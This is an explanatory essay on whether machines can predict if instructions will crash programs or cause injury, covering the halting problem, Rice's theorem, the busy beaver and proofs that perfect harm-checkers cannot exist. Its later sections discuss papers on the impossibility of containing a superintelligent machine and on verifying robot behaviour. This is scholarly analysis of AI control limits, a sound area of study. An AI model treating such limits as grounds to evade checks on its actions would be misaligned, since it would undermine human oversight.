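# Can a Machine Know Whether an Instruction Will Crash a Program or Injure Someone?

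## What separates carrying out an instruction from knowing its result?

A computer carries out instructions, and a program is a list of them. In the narrowest sense, an instruction is one small step, such as adding two numbers. People also use the word for a line of code, a command to an operating system, a motion command to a robot, or an order in plain English. Since the first computers ran, computer scientists have asked whether a machine can tell beforehand what an instruction will lead to. Programs now control robot arms as well as calculations, so the answer affects people's safety as well as whether the software keeps working.

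The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described the digital computer in a way that still applies. It has a store, which holds numbers; an executive unit, which performs the individual operations; and a control, which ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order. His sample instruction adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. The machine holds this instruction as ten digits, 6809430217, and the last two specify the operation.

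The machine's state at any moment is the contents of the store and the place the control has reached in the list. Input is anything that arrives from outside, such as a number someone types or a reading from a sensor. Each step produces the next state from the current state and the input. Unless the machine contains a random element, only one next state is possible.

Take a program of three lines that divides 100 by a whole number the user types:

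```
n = number typed by the user
q = 100 / n
print q
```

If the user types 4, the program prints 25. If the user types 0, the first line stores 0, and the second passes 100 and 0 to the processor's dividing circuit. Division by 0 has no answer, so on many processors the circuit signals an error. Unless the programmer wrote code to handle it, the operating system ends the program before the third line runs. A program crashes when it stops abnormally like this, after an operation it cannot complete. No part of the machine has failed, and every step happened as the processor's designers and the program's author specified.

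### Executing, predicting, understanding

A machine needs very little information to execute a step. A dividing circuit, for example, takes two numbers as input and has no access to the rest of the program, let alone to the user.

Predicting the result of a step takes a further calculation, which has to finish before the step begins. This is easy for the division program. A programmer adds a line between the first and the second that tests whether n is 0, and the crash never happens. Programmers write such lines every day, so machines can sometimes foresee a crash.

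Knowing an instruction's result is different from understanding why it matters. Suppose q is the number of drops of a medicine in each dose, or each diner's share of a restaurant bill. The machine's state can be identical in both cases, but a wrong value is dangerous only in the first. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The factory works perfectly, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

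In this section, a machine knows the result of an instruction if it reaches the correct answer before the instruction runs, by a method that does not depend on luck. This does not require consciousness. A program that prints "safe" for every instruction does not know the result, even though it will be right most of the time.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's surprise

The difference between carrying out an instruction and knowing its result was recognized before electronic computers existed. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never completed. She warned readers not to expect original ideas from the engine: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She also pointed out that nobody needed to have worked out a formula before giving it to the engine, as long as somebody knew the series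 of operations. So she accepted that people could order a calculation without knowing its result.

Turing took Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines might think, and he answered a variant of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he hadn't calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated hurriedly and taken risks. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He also noted in a footnote that Lovelace did not use the word "only" when she wrote that the engine can do what we know how to order, so her sentence does not rule out its doing other things.

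Turing was explaining why people are surprised, but the fallacy is as easy to commit about machines. A computer can store the three lines of the division program and the typed 0, which together determine the crash, without having computed that a crash is coming. Something has to compute that conclusion, and if the program doesn't test for zero, only the division itself does.

Ten years later the same dispute arose in the journal *Science*. Wiener attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, too late to prevent a disaster. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his main point, that a machine is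 not a genie and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction.

Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel's claim is about where a result comes from and Wiener's is about when anyone finds out about it. The programmer and the user together caused the division program to crash, even if neither foresaw it.

### The argument in four steps

The problem extends beyond arithmetic to instructions whose results can depend on their surroundings. A command to delete a price list succeeds at once, but if a billing program opens that list every midnight and its author made no provision for a missing file, the program crashes hours later. If the file was a forgotten duplicate, nothing crashes. Similarly, an instruction to move a robot arm's gripper to a point above a bench may send it through empty air or into somebody's hand.

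The argument that a machine cannot know such results runs as follows.

1. The machine carries out each instruction exactly.
2. What follows from an instruction depends on the rest of the program, on the input and on the surrounding world.
3. No general method computes in advance what will follow, for every program and every input.
4. So a machine cannot in general know whether an instruction will crash a program or injure someone.

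The examples establish premise 2. The same division is harmless after a test for zero, and the same arm movement is harmless in an empty room.

Premise 3 is the one that needs proof. Its strict form is a theorem about idealised computers with unlimited storage, and the proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing wrote that, given a machine's initial state and inputs, it appears always possible to predict all its future states. This does not contradict the theorem, because he was describing machines with a finite number of states. His method was to have another computer imitate the first, which gives warning of a crash only if the imitation runs ahead of the original. For a real computer with finite storage and known inputs, a method therefore exists in principle, but the calculation is too long to be practical.

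In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) extend the claim from whether a program stops to whether it injures people. They describe a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and then acts on the world. They argue that no procedure can decide, for every R and every D, whether the run will harm people. The paper opens with Turing's remark about surprise, which fits the theorem rather badly. Turing was surprised because he had not calculated enough, which he could have fixed by calculating more, but further calculation along the same lines does not help where no algorithm exists.

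In the conclusion, "in general" means that no single method gives the right answer for every instruction. Some instructions can still be predicted, as the one-line test for zero shows.

### How exactly do machines carry out instructions?

Premise 1 holds by definition for what Turing called abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no parts that can fail. A physical computer does have such parts, so it can make what he called "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault. He distinguished these from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly types out something false.

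Most software is written on the assumption that a faulty processor will visibly stop. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, called that assumption a fiction, after Google had observed fleeting calculation errors that factory tests had missed. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, later reported that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory fails to catch, whereas the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 of every million can produce wrong results without any sign of an error. In tests of such processors from two of Google's computing platforms, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 1,200 hours.

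These errors are also erratic. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, ran programs that execute an instruction twice with the same inputs and compare the outputs. On defective servers the outputs sometimes differed, depending on what else the processor had been doing. The programs exposed 100 defective servers, but of those the team analysed, only one repeated its errors when a single instruction was tested on its own. A correct result in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the processor will execute the instruction correctly inside a long program. Still, about 999 chips in 1,000 show no such fault, and for most purposes exact execution is a very good approximation.

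The approximation is poorer for motors. A robot's controller turns "move to this point" into currents for the joint motors, measures where the joints are and corrects any difference from where they should be. The arm comes to rest near the point, but a heavy load or a worn gear can leave it farther away.

Ordinary language poses a different difficulty, because an instruction may have no exact meaning for the machine to follow. Turing's ten-digit instruction has a single meaning, fixed by the machine's builders, but "Clear the table" could mean taking the plates to the kitchen or sweeping everything onto the floor. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that fulfils a man's wish for £200 to the letter. The man's son dies in the machinery at work, and the factory sends the father £200 in consolation.

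Unreliable execution makes results harder to predict, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion. Premise 1 is in the argument to rule out the easy explanation that machines cause crashes and injuries only when they fail to follow instructions.

### Four reasons for not knowing

A machine can lack the answer for several reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

For some questions about what a program will do, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In 1950, Turing gave the example of asking whether a machine, given its description, will ever answer "Yes" to any question. No computer, however fast and even with unlimited storage, can answer every question of this form correctly. Asking about one particular program instead of all programs helps, as does accepting "don't know" as an answer.

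More often an algorithm exists but the calculation would take too long. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer of his day at about 2<sup>165,000</sup>, far too many to check one by one. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with six working states, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that takes more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before it stops. Nobody could watch it run for that long, so establishing this took mathematical shortcuts, and by premise 3 no single set of shortcuts covers every program. Much shorter delays matter when something is moving, as in Wiener's example of a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts.

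A machine may also lack the facts it needs. The division program cannot calculate whether the user's number will be 0 before the user types it, but one comparison is enough afterwards, so what the machine can know depends on when it checks. The robot arm presents a harder problem, because the machine needs the position of a hand that its camera may not show and that may move in the next half second. Turing observed that in the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Digital computers avoid this sensitivity because their states are far enough apart not to be confused, so a stored divisor is clearly either 0 or not. A robot's surroundings are not so clearly divided into separate states, and better sensors reduce the uncertainty without removing it.

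Finally, nobody may have defined "harm". A crash has a definition that a machine can check, but somebody has to decide whether injury includes a bruise, a fright, or a strain that only shows after a year of repeated movements. A controller might precisely predict the arm's path and the force of its contact with a person's wrist without determining whether that contact is harm. Turing doubted that anyone could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. He imagined a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. He thought stopping was probably the safest choice, but that it might well cause some further difficulty later.

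## Can a program decide whether any other program will crash?

No program can correctly decide whether every other program will crash. The proof begins with a simpler question, whether a program ever stops. Turing's paper with the underlying result appeared in January 1937. The paper doesn't use the word "halting", and the name "halting problem" probably comes from the mathematician Martin Davis, who was using it in lectures by 1952.

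A decider for the halting problem would have to answer every question correctly in a finite time, but it could take a century over each one. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that the theorem rules out slow deciders as well as fast ones.

### The halting proof

Suppose somebody has written such a decider and named it H. It takes two inputs, the text of a program and the data for that program to work on. H prints "stops" if the program would eventually stop on that data, and "runs forever" if it would not. With H as a component, a programmer can write a short program D:

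```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) is "stops":
        repeat forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

D receives the text of a program p and gives H that text twice, once as the program and once as the data. Using a program's text as data is common. Compilers take program text as input and translate it into instructions for the processor, and a compiler can translate its own text.

Suppose we run D on its own text. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops at once. H always gives one of these two answers, so it is wrong either way. We assumed only that H exists, so that assumption must be false.

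The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so for any proposed H it gives a specific program D on which H fails. H wrongly predicts that D will stop, wrongly predicts that D will run forever, or never answers. Adding D to a table of exceptions doesn't fix the problem, because the repaired H is a different program and the same method produces a new D for it.

The theorem shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. Any one program on a particular input either stops or runs forever. If one program always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is therefore right about that case, though neither is right about every case.

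### From stopping to crashing

A program can run forever without crashing, so the halting theorem does not yet settle the question about crashes. A second program, C, connects the two. Take any program T and any input I, and write:

```
run T on I inside an interpreter that catches T's errors
q = 1 / 0
```

The first line of C runs T on I through an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions one at a time and carries them out. If T tries to divide by zero or read memory it does not own, the interpreter skips the operation and records that T has ended, and C moves on to its second line. The first line therefore cannot crash, though it may run forever. The second line crashes whenever the computer reaches it. So C crashes exactly when T stops on I, whether T finishes normally or hits an error.

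Suppose somebody has a perfect crash detector. To find out whether T stops on I, they write C and give it to the detector. They can write C quickly and never have to run it, however long T would run. T stops if the detector prints "crashes" and runs forever if it prints "never crashes". The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect crash detector exists.

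Computer scientists call this kind of translation a reduction. It turns every halting question into a crash question, so a general method for predicting crashes could also be used to answer every halting question.

Division by zero is only an example here, and any operation that always crashes would do. Language designers could remove this crash by making the computer check every divisor and print a warning instead of dividing by zero. But the same construction shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever print that warning.

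### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs, which for the theorem means the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Two programs that always produce the same results therefore both have the property or both lack it. "Prints 25 when the user types 4" is a semantic property, while "contains a division sign" is a property of the program's text that a simple search can check. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

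The proof uses the same trick as program C. For the property of computing squares, it constructs a program that first runs T on I and then prints the square of whatever number the user typed. This program computes squares if T stops and prints nothing if T runs forever. An algorithm that could recognise every squaring program would therefore also determine whether T stops. The same method works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If a program that never produces output has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.

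Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem without the word "semantic", as if it covered every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the theory's idealised computer. That version is false, because some Turing machines have more than ten states and others do not, and counting the states settles which are which. Some facts about a program's run also fall outside the theorem. Running a program for 1,000 steps on a given input, for instance, shows whether it stops within 1,000 steps on that input. The theorem covers crashes if a crash counts as one of the possible results, and the reduction above covers them in any case.

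A program's text can also provide good evidence about its behaviour. A program without loops, jumps or procedures that call themselves must stop, and a search of the text can confirm that it has none of these. Many programs with loops also stop, but this test does not identify them.

In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) presents Rice's theorem as a limit on what any tool for analysing or verifying programs can promise, and argues that anyone who treats such a guarantee as total is making a false claim. This is right about a tool that is supposed to judge every program, but it doesn't rule out a complete guarantee for one particular program. Dougherty also applies the point to automated content moderation, where it is weaker because moderation systems judge posts and images, which are not programs.

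### What running a program can reveal

Running any program in an interpreter will eventually reveal a crash if there is one. If the program crashes at step five million, the interpreter detects the crash then. If the program never crashes, the interpreter may run forever without ever ruling out a crash at the next step. Computer scientists call a problem semi-decidable when a method eventually confirms every "yes" but may never confirm a "no".

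The method also works when the input is unknown. The interpreter runs the program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input causes a crash, the interpreter eventually finds it.

No method can eventually confirm every program that never crashes. If one existed, a programmer could run it alongside the interpreter, and one of the two would eventually give an answer for any program. Together they would make a perfect crash detector, which cannot exist. So any fixed collection of methods for proving that programs are free of crashes will fail to confirm some crash-free programs.

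Even a very short program can leave mathematicians unable to say whether it always stops. This one starts from a positive whole number:

```
n = number typed by the user
while n is not 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    otherwise:    n = 3 * n + 1
q = 1 / 0
```

If the user types 7, n becomes 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. The program then leaves the loop and crashes on the last line. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every starting number. If it is true, this program crashes for every user.

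Nobody has proved the conjecture. Angeltveit (2026, *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*) writes that a proof appears out of reach with current techniques. Barina had already checked every starting number below 2<sup>71</sup>, about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and Angeltveit expects that a new algorithm could reach 2<sup>77</sup> with similar computing resources. That would cover 64 times as many numbers but leave infinitely many unchecked. A counterexample might enter a different cycle, which a computer could detect when a value repeated. It might instead grow without end, in which case running the calculation for longer would never show that it fails to reach 1.

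The Collatz conjecture is unproved, but it is not undecidable in the sense used here. It is a single yes-or-no question, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, though nobody knows which.

### A marked instruction in a program that always finishes

The programs in the halting proof may run forever, but much practical software consists of routines that have to finish quickly. Englert and colleagues proved that the crash question is undecidable even for programs that are certain to finish.

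In their example, a suspected saboteur has written the software for an automatic switch at a railway junction, and she hands over its complete source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise release her. The robot has all the information it needs, nothing happens by chance, and one of the two choices is clearly right. She also promises that the software runs in linear time, which means that for an input of n bits it always finishes within c·n + c steps, where c is a fixed number. If c is 10, an input of 100 bits takes at most 1,010 steps.

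Proposition 10 in their paper concerns a program A of this kind, with one instruction marked i. The robot receives the program, the mark and the number c, and may rely on the promise about running time. The proposition states that no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes A carry out instruction i.

The proof is another reduction. It begins with an arbitrary halting question, whether a program B stops on data y, and builds a program A that has both B and y stored inside it:

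```
A(z):
    n = number of bits in z
    carry out the first n steps of B on y
    if B has stopped: go to line i
    otherwise: stop
line i:
    stop
```

A uses only the length of its input z. It always finishes because it simulates at most n steps of B. Counting those steps also takes time, but Englert and colleagues cite a 1982 counter design that keeps the total time within c·n + c.

Suppose B stops on y after 1,000 steps. Every input of 1,000 bits or more then reaches line i, and shorter inputs end at the ordinary stop. If B never stops on y, no input reaches line i. Line i is therefore reachable if and only if B stops on y, so an algorithm that could always decide whether line i is reachable would solve the halting problem.

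If the programmer replaces the stop at line i with a division by zero, the result applies to crashes. Even for programs that always finish promptly, no algorithm can always determine whether some input will crash them. Testing the program above on every input of up to 999 bits would reveal nothing wrong with it.

The problem is difficult only because the number of possible inputs is unlimited. For any single input, the robot can run the program to the end and see whether it reaches line i. Real software contains instructions that run only on a rare input. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, whose effects appeared only on particular dates.

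A robot that follows any fixed procedure will therefore sometimes decide wrongly about the engineer or never reach a decision. If it runs the software on one input after another, it never releases an innocent engineer, because it never finishes checking. Englert and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a human guard could do better. They also concede that such cases may be rare and artificial. How rare is surprisingly hard to say, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion that are difficult depends on how one encodes them.

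They recommend requiring the producer of an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends, even though no method is guaranteed to find one. The requirement also leaves the work of finding the proof to the producer, who knows why the software is supposed to be safe.

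### Does finite memory remove the problem?

One objection is that real computers have limited storage. A computer with n bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, can be in at most 2<sup>n</sup> states. If it receives no further input and contains no random element, then within 2<sup>n</sup> steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore find out whether the program will ever crash by running a copy of the computer for 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

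Input does not change this in principle. For each state, the checker can list the next state for every possible input symbol, then follow every branch until no new states turn up. If A runs on a machine with a fixed amount of memory, a computer can answer even the question about instruction i this way.

So the objection is correct, and the undecidability theorems do not strictly apply to any computer ever built. But one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, allows about 10<sup>2466</sup> states. A checker that examined a billion states a second for ten billion years would cover about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The checker also needs room for a copy of the machine's memory and a counter of the same size, so a machine cannot use this method on its own full memory.

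These figures describe the worst case. A program that counts to ten and stops visits only a few states, however large the memory is. Verification tools rely on such regularities to handle huge numbers of states at once, and when they find none, they may have to report "unknown".

### The five-state busy beaver

For any finite collection of programs, a table of correct answers exists, and a program could decide every case correctly by looking it up in that table, but someone has to work out the answers first. The best-documented attempt to do this covers some of the smallest computers that can be defined.

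A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells. In the simplest version, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and all the cells start at 0. At each step the machine reads one cell and, depending on the symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and changes state or halts. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game, in which the goal is to find how much a machine with a given number of states can do before it halts. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts.

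Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether any n-state machine that starts on an empty tape will halt. If the machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will run forever. Therefore, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, but mathematicians can try to find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The question was whether any other five-state machine runs longer before halting. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, about 40 machines were still in doubt, probably the 43 that Georgi Georgiev's search program had left undecided in 2003. Researchers believed that these machines never halt but had no proof.

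A group of mostly amateur researchers who worked together online has since settled them all. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. One member had released the proof in spring 2024 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but the group left out redundant variants and had to examine only 181,385,789. The proof establishes whether each of these halts.

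The machines that halt were easy to identify, because a modern computer can run 47 million steps without difficulty. Nearly all the work went into proving that the others never halt, which cannot be done just by running them.

Most of these proofs use the same idea, which a small program can illustrate. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and crashes the program if it ever reaches 7. Since 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, the counter never reaches 7, and we know without running the program that it never crashes. For the Turing machines, the group wrote programs that searched for a set of situations like the even numbers here. The set had to include the starting position and exclude every halting position, and no step could lead out of it.

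These programs failed on 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One machine falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, too many for any computer to run one by one. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had earlier found S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

With six states, even machines that halt can run too long to simulate directly. Kropitz's 2010 machine no longer holds the record. The current champion runs for more steps than a tower of powers 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup>… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Blanchard and colleagues also list six-state machines for which halting is an open question, and they believe it is a mathematically hard one.

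Somewhat larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Une IA résout l'hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), specialists in proof-checking software confirmed the next day that the proof was formally valid. If they are right, the 744-state machine runs forever, a result that took about 17 million lines of code to establish.

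One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If the theory is free of contradictions, the machine never halts. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the theory cannot then prove that it is free of contradictions, so no proof within it, however long, can show that the machine never halts. Such a proof would need stronger assumptions.

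The number of states in a machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to inspect for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from the busy beaver that a superintelligent machine would be even harder to inspect because it would have vastly more states. But a payroll program is enormous compared with a five-state machine, and the people who wrote it can usually explain why each loop ends because they understood the job it had to do. Nobody designed the 13 difficult machines for any purpose. The search found them because it covered every possible machine, and a general method would have to handle programs like these too.

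## Do the impossibility proofs extend to harm?

The impossibility proofs do extend to harm in one sense. If a program injures someone only after another calculation stops, then predicting the injury is as hard as predicting whether the calculation stops, which no algorithm can do for every calculation. Three groups of researchers published proofs along these lines between 2014 and 2021. But each proof depends on assumptions about what counts as harm, how the machine is connected to the world and which programs it might run. Those assumptions determine how far the results apply to real robots.

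### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert and colleagues devised a case in which a robot guarding an engineer has to find out whether her railway software would ever send a train towards people at work. They reached it through three simpler cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children and the only other track leads to some workmen, so there is no good choice. In the second, a bystander can stop a villain from moving the switch only by shooting her, but the villain is about to change her mind. In the third, the villain is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid and the bystander doesn't know it. A human would do no better than a robot in any of these cases.

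The engineer's case removes all three difficulties, yet no algorithm always finds the right choice. This is in large part because the robot must either hold the engineer or release her and let her install the software.

A real railway company could release her and decline to install the software. It could also fit a mechanical lock that holds the switch in place while people are on the other track. Either would protect the workers without anyone answering the undecidable question.

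Englert and colleagues also give a military version in which refusing to decide is not safe. In it, terrorists have tampered with the software of some driverless convoy vehicles, causing crashes that kill hundreds of people. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the autopilot's program. They must use deadly force if, and only if, the program is malicious, so a mistake in either direction can kill people.

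### A harmful routine behind an arbitrary calculation

Alfonseca and colleagues put the harm into the program itself. They start from a best case, in which somebody has already worked out exactly what harm is and written it in a programming language. A function Harm(R, D) would then report whether running program R on input D harms humans. A second function, Control(R, D), would block the run if Harm reported "true" and allow it otherwise. To show that Harm cannot exist, they define a short program:

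```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is a routine that injures people and finishes in finite time. The rest of the argument is the same reduction as for crashes, with an injury in place of the division by zero. A correct Harm function could be used to determine whether T stops on I, so no such function exists.

Dividing by zero fails wherever the computer is, but swinging a robot arm injures someone only if someone is within reach. The proof therefore needs a routine that is certain to cause harm in the situation described by D, so that all the uncertainty comes from T.

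The proof also works only if T is harmless while it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. That is true of the mathematical object, but a robot that runs T is a physical machine, and a delay while it calculates can cause harm. Suppose a care robot has lifted a patient out of bed when it starts running T. If T never stops, the robot never puts the patient down. The patient comes to harm whether or not T stops, so we can no longer tell from a report of harm whether T stops.

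The theorem also applies only when the question has no time limit and asks whether the program will ever cause harm. Some programs run for so long before they stop that no people would still be alive to be injured. If we ask only whether HaltHarm will injure someone within 100 years, on a computer that carries out ten billion steps a second, we can get the answer early by running T for about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps on a faster computer.

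### Must a superintelligent machine be able to run any program?

The HaltHarm proof is about all programs taken together. To apply it to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's program R can simulate any Turing machine, that R's language contains HarmHumans(), and that the state of the world D can include any input for a Turing machine. D might then include the text of HaltHarm along with a Turing machine T and its input I, and R might run HaltHarm on them. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every D whether this one program R will cause harm.

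Memory limits aside, even an ordinary laptop can run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". Their assumption that R can run any program also makes it easy to show that R could harm someone, because some input makes it run HarmHumans() at once. But no program can correctly sort every input to R into harmful and harmless.

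Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied soon after a journal published the paper in 2021. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

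The CSER researchers also reject the assumption about superintelligence. They argue that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has a stated property, works for restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions.

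CSER has the better logical argument. A problem can be very hard without requiring a machine to run whatever program its input contains. Neither side settles whether a machine restricted in this way would be capable enough. A coding assistant is useful partly because it can run programs that nobody wrote in advance, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues. But its operators can keep it away from motors, bank accounts and other people's computers, which leaves it far fewer ways to carry out anything like HarmHumans().

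CSER's researchers also say that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is roughly true of software that people write for a purpose, but the Collatz program is only a few lines long, and no known method can determine whether it always halts. The researchers concede that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which they regard as a great potential source of risk.

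In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that "such containment" is impossible. In the journal version they wrote "total containment", which describes the result better. Their definition requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A guard that blocks every program would prevent all the harm those programs might do, and would fail the definition only because it also blocks harmless ones. The proof concerns perfect sorting, so it doesn't rule out a checker that is sometimes too cautious.

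### Robots that never stop

HaltHarm either finishes or runs forever, while a robot's control program is supposed to keep running until somebody switches the robot off. The control program repeatedly reads the sensors, plans an action and carries it out, and each round has to end quickly. Rice's theorem is about the output a program gives for each input, so it doesn't directly cover a program that keeps receiving new input and acting.

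Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) give a proof designed for robots in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They ask whether an observer who has a robot's program and can watch the robot for any finite time can always tell if it will follow a given rule. The rule can be a law, an ethical code or any other formally stated constraint.

The rule has to be non-trivial, which means that some robot program always obeys it, but replacing that program's actions with certain others while the robot is running would let the robot keep working and sometimes break the rule. For example, a robot arm that never leaves its closed cabinet obeys the rule "never strike a person". If it began reaching into a busy corridor at full speed, it would eventually break that rule.

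Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann then combine the two kinds of behaviour in one program. M stands for any Turing machine running on a fixed input.

```
obey = true
repeat:
    read the sensors
    plan the next action
    if obey:
        carry out the safe action
        run M for another 100 steps
        if M has stopped: obey = false
    otherwise:
        carry out the unsafe action
```

The robot obeys the rule forever if M never stops, but if M stops, the robot switches to the unsafe actions and eventually breaks the rule. An algorithm that could always determine whether a robot will obey would therefore solve the halting problem. Watching the robot doesn't help, because an observer sees only safe actions until M stops.

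This construction avoids the problem with the care robot. The program runs M in small portions between actions, so the robot continues to act safely and on time however long M takes. The construction assumes unlimited memory, because M may need more and more storage as it runs and the robot has to store M's current state between rounds. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann admit that this assumption is too strong in practice, even for robots with many terabytes.

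### A robot that does the opposite of the prediction

For robots with limited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use another argument, which doesn't rely on the halting problem. It concerns messages between robots. Suppose one robot is approaching a red traffic light, and another can send it either "stop" or "drive on". Telling it to drive on would be incitement to break the law.

Suppose also that somebody has a checker that predicts whether such a message will be lawful. The checker receives the sender's program, the receiver's program, the receiver's current state and its situation. It always answers "yes" or "no" in a finite time. Now an engineer writes this program, called A:

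```
when robot B is at a red light:
    ask the checker: if a robot with B's program sent a message
        to robot B here, would the message be lawful?
    if "yes": send "drive on"
    if "no":  send "stop"
```

The engineer installs A on two robots, and one of them meets the other at a red light. B's program is now also A, so the sender is asking the checker about the message it is about to send. If the checker answers "yes", the robot sends "drive on", which is unlawful. If the checker answers "no", the robot sends "stop", which is lawful, so the checker is wrong either way.

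A checker that simulated the robots would never reach an answer. To simulate A, it would have to simulate A's call to the checker, which would start another simulation of A, and so on. But the proof doesn't depend on how the checker works. It rules out even a checker that can compute things no algorithm can, as long as it gives the robot the same answer it gives the observer.

Limited memory makes the construction a little more complicated. A must apply the checker only to robots whose programs are no longer than its own, so that it has room for a copy. Two robots with the same program always meet this condition. The checker must also be feasible in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's sense, meaning that its time and memory stay within limits set by the size of its inputs, because otherwise a robot could not use it.

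So the proof depends on the robot's access to the checker. If the checker runs only on a much larger computer that the robots cannot reach, A cannot query it and the contradiction disappears. The proof also requires that, in situations that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call exceptional, the sender's message depend only on the receiver's program, state and surroundings. Without this rule, two robots with the same program might send different messages because their own internal states differed, and the checker's answer about one would not have to hold for the other.

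The checker also has to predict the message from the programs. In the robots' cycle, planning comes before acting, so the sender chooses its message before sending it. A component that read the message in between could block "drive on" by comparing two pieces of text. A cannot defeat this component, because it makes no prediction for A to contradict. Physical harm is harder to detect, since the text of a message doesn't show whether anyone is on the crossing. The theorem doesn't address that problem, because it covers only the message and not what the receiving robot does next.

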